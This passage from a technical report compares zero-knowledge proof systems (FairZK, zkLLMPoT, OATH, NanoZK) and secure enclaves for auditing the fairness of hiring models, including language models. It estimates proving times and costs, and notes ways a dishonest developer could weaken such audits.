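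Larger networks were still out of reach. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, cite an estimate of 115 days for an OATH audit of a network with 42.5 million parameters. Their own system took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million, on a single core of a laptop. It is so much faster because it never runs the model on anyone. Instead, it calculates an upper limit on unfairness from the weights and some population statistics, which could come from a census. For logistic regression, the limit is

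gap in average scores ≤ ¼ |w · d| + ½ (|w| · s)

Here w is the list of weights, d is the difference between the two groups' average characteristics, and s is the greatest distance between anyone's characteristics and their group's average. For a neural network, the program applies a similar calculation layer by layer.

These limits are far too high to be useful as limits. A gap can't exceed 1, but the proved limits for the small neural networks ranged from about 10 to 2,022. Zhang and colleagues call tighter limits an open problem and suggest using the number as a score to compare models with the same architecture and population statistics. The score ranked the models correctly within each dataset and type of model. But two networks with true gaps of 0.095 and 0.007 scored 57.0 and 54.8, so an auditor could hardly tell an unfair model from a nearly fair one.

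A developer could also lower the limit without making the model fairer. Dividing every weight in the logistic regression by 100 divides the limit by 100, but with a cut-off score of 0.5, every applicant gets the same decision as before. The proof would still be valid because the average scores would be closer together. FairZK shows that a proof about a large model can be quick, but it doesn't yet provide a usable fairness audit.

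### Proofs for language models

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, returned to running the model on test cases, this time with language models of up to 13 billion parameters. It proves only the finished model's calculations on the test, not how the developer trained the model, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took. An earlier system that did prove training needed 882 seconds for a single step on a network with about 10 million parameters, and training a language model takes a great many steps.

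Its suggested fairness measure is the difference in *loss* between two sets of texts, rather than a difference in selection rates. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so this could show whether the model handles one dialect worse than another. The auditor may instead choose another measure, such as a score based on the model's raw outputs, and could use it to compare how strongly the model leans towards "yes" for men's and women's CVs.

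Liang and colleagues report a headline time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text. They timed the main operations separately on one GPU, using synthetic numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the times, some of which they estimated from measurements at other sizes. This is good evidence that the main calculations are fast enough to be practical, but they did not time a complete audit or measure whether any model was fair.

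| System | What the proof shows | Largest model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One applicant's decision doesn't depend on a sensitive trait | About 130 parameters | Minutes per applicant |
| PANDA | Small changes to one input don't change the decision | 2.9 million | 5 minutes |
| OATH | The gap among real customers is within a tolerance | 42.5 million (estimated) | 115 days (estimated) |
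| FairZK | The gap in average scores is below a limit, usually far above 1 | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The chosen measure has a certain value on the auditor's test | 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512 tokens, main operations only |

### The cost of an audit

An unpaired test needs about 7,540 CVs to measure a gap to within two percentage points at the selection rates used earlier. If each CV needs its own proof, and one GPU does all the work, the time is

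7,540 × 131 seconds ≈ 988,000 seconds ≈ 11 days

Using matched pairs would take much less time. About 550 pairs were enough for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the 1,100 proofs for that many pairs would take about 40 hours. The developer would also have to commit to the weights once per version, which takes roughly half an hour for a model of this size. Checking each proof takes less than half a second, so the auditor could check all 7,540 proofs in about an hour.

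A CV with a job description and the vendor's instructions may well exceed 512 tokens. Most of the proving time goes on *attention*, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, and this part takes roughly four times as long to prove when the text doubles in length. At 1,024 tokens, the 11 days would probably become more than a month. Models that reason at length before answering would take longer still, because the proof would have to cover the reasoning too.

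Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but the open-weight MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as the largest model in the zkLLMPoT benchmarks. Across those benchmarks, model size rose 104-fold while proving time rose only 8.3-fold. If that trend continued, the 7,540 proofs for a 229-billion-parameter model would take about six weeks on one GPU, or about 200 days if proving time instead grew in proportion to size.

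Separate queries can have separate proofs, so many GPUs can share the work. If the work divided evenly, 100 GPUs would finish the 13-billion-parameter audit in under three hours and the slower 229-billion-parameter one in two days. A company that trains frontier models could afford that once per version. A larger obstacle than computing time seems to be that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete fairness audit of this kind on a large language model.

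### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the developer calculated the agreed measure correctly on the agreed data, so any weakness in the measure or the data remains. For example, a proof based on Karvonen and Marks's plain prompt would have been valid but would have missed the bias that realistic prompts revealed. Cryptography can't prevent this, so the auditor has to choose realistic tests.

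Allowing the developer to supply the data is riskier. In OATH's first stage, the developer chooses a *calibration dataset*, adjusts the model's cut-offs so that the gap on that dataset is small, and proves the result. A dishonest developer could choose people on whom the model looks fair. Franzese and colleagues considered letting the auditor supply this dataset, but objected that collecting it would be expensive and that a dishonest auditor could rig it. They rely instead on the later audit of real customers, which would expose a model that is fair only on the calibration data.

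Luck and colleagues rated OATH and FairProof as resistant to their attack. Franzese-McLaughlin worked on both OATH and the paper that rated it, but the rating follows from the simple point that a developer can't tailor a model to customers who haven't applied yet. OATH assumes that customers state their group truthfully, that the developer can't invent customers, and that the developer, the auditor and the customers don't collude. The last assumption is harder to rely on when the developer pays the auditor.

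The test CVs also lose their secrecy. In zkLLMPoT, the developer receives them after committing, which is too late to change the audited version but early enough to prepare the next one. FairZK can avoid this because a third party can hold a secret dataset, calculate the population statistics from it, and prove them correct without revealing the records. That took 13.6 seconds for a dataset of about 45,000 people. This solves the auditor's half of the mutual privacy problem well, but for now it comes with FairZK's loose limits.

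A proof also doesn't explain a disparity. An auditor who learns that a model favours men by six points still doesn't know whether the cause is the training data, the instructions or something inside the network. In principle, a developer could prove the result of almost any calculation on the model's weights, including an experiment that removes information about sex from its activations. But the auditor would have to specify each experiment in advance, which is poorly suited to tracing a bias by trial and error.

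### Tying each decision to the audited model

After an audit, the developer could still serve customers a different model. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) addresses this with a proof for each answer. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model. When the model answers a query, the developer proves each layer's calculation separately and links the proofs so that each layer's output must be the next layer's input. A rejected applicant, or an auditor acting for them, could then check that the answer came from the model the developer committed to.

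The proofs are small, at about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model, but slow to make. Wang measured complete layers only at small sizes. Proving a full answer from GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, would take a projected 14 minutes, or about 2 minutes with 12 GPUs in parallel. Wang recommends the method for spot checks and for important decisions that can wait, and leaves live conversation to other methods, including enclaves. Hiring decisions can usually wait a few minutes, but the method would be too slow for a vendor that screens thousands of CVs a day to prove every answer.

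OATH works with any method of proving a model's answers, so a vendor could reduce the work by collecting fingerprints from all its applicants and later proving only a sample of 7,600 decisions. Proving them at zkLLMPoT's speed for a 13-billion-parameter model would take one GPU about 12 days, however many people had applied. The vendor would also have to commit to its instructions and cut-off, and the committed weights would have to be the ones in use. But zkLLMPoT proves results for a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, and rounding could slightly alter the gap between groups.

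### Proofs compared with enclaves

A zero-knowledge proof gives much better protection than an enclave against a developer that controls the hardware. Physical access to a machine can be enough to forge an enclave's attestation, but it doesn't help to forge a zero-knowledge proof. The weights can also stay in the developer's own data centre, whereas an independently hosted enclave requires sending an encrypted copy elsewhere. This is a considerable advantage for a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

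The auditor still has to trust the software that checks the proof and the mathematics behind it. zkLLMPoT and NanoZK both rely on the difficulty of the *discrete logarithm* problem, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve. In zkLLMPoT, a developer with such a computer could forge proofs, but the computer would not reveal the weights behind old commitments, because random numbers hide them completely.

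Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs and slow large models only slightly. A GPU normally processes 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model in less than a second, so a proof that takes 131 seconds is more than a hundred times slower. An enclave can also keep the test CVs from the developer if a trustworthy host runs it. It can run almost any program that both sides approve, whereas a proof system needs specially designed mathematics for each type of calculation, which makes open-ended white-box work difficult.

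The two methods could work together. Suppose the developer commits to its weights and then runs the whole audit in an enclave on its own premises. The auditor can't rule out a physical attack on the enclave, but could pick 100 answers at random and ask for a proof of each. If the developer had falsified 5% of the answers, the auditor would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proofs would take under four hours on one GPU. The enclave would have to run the same integer version of the model that the proofs cover. The developer would see the 100 CVs chosen for checking, but the auditor could keep the rest for another audit if nobody had breached the enclave.
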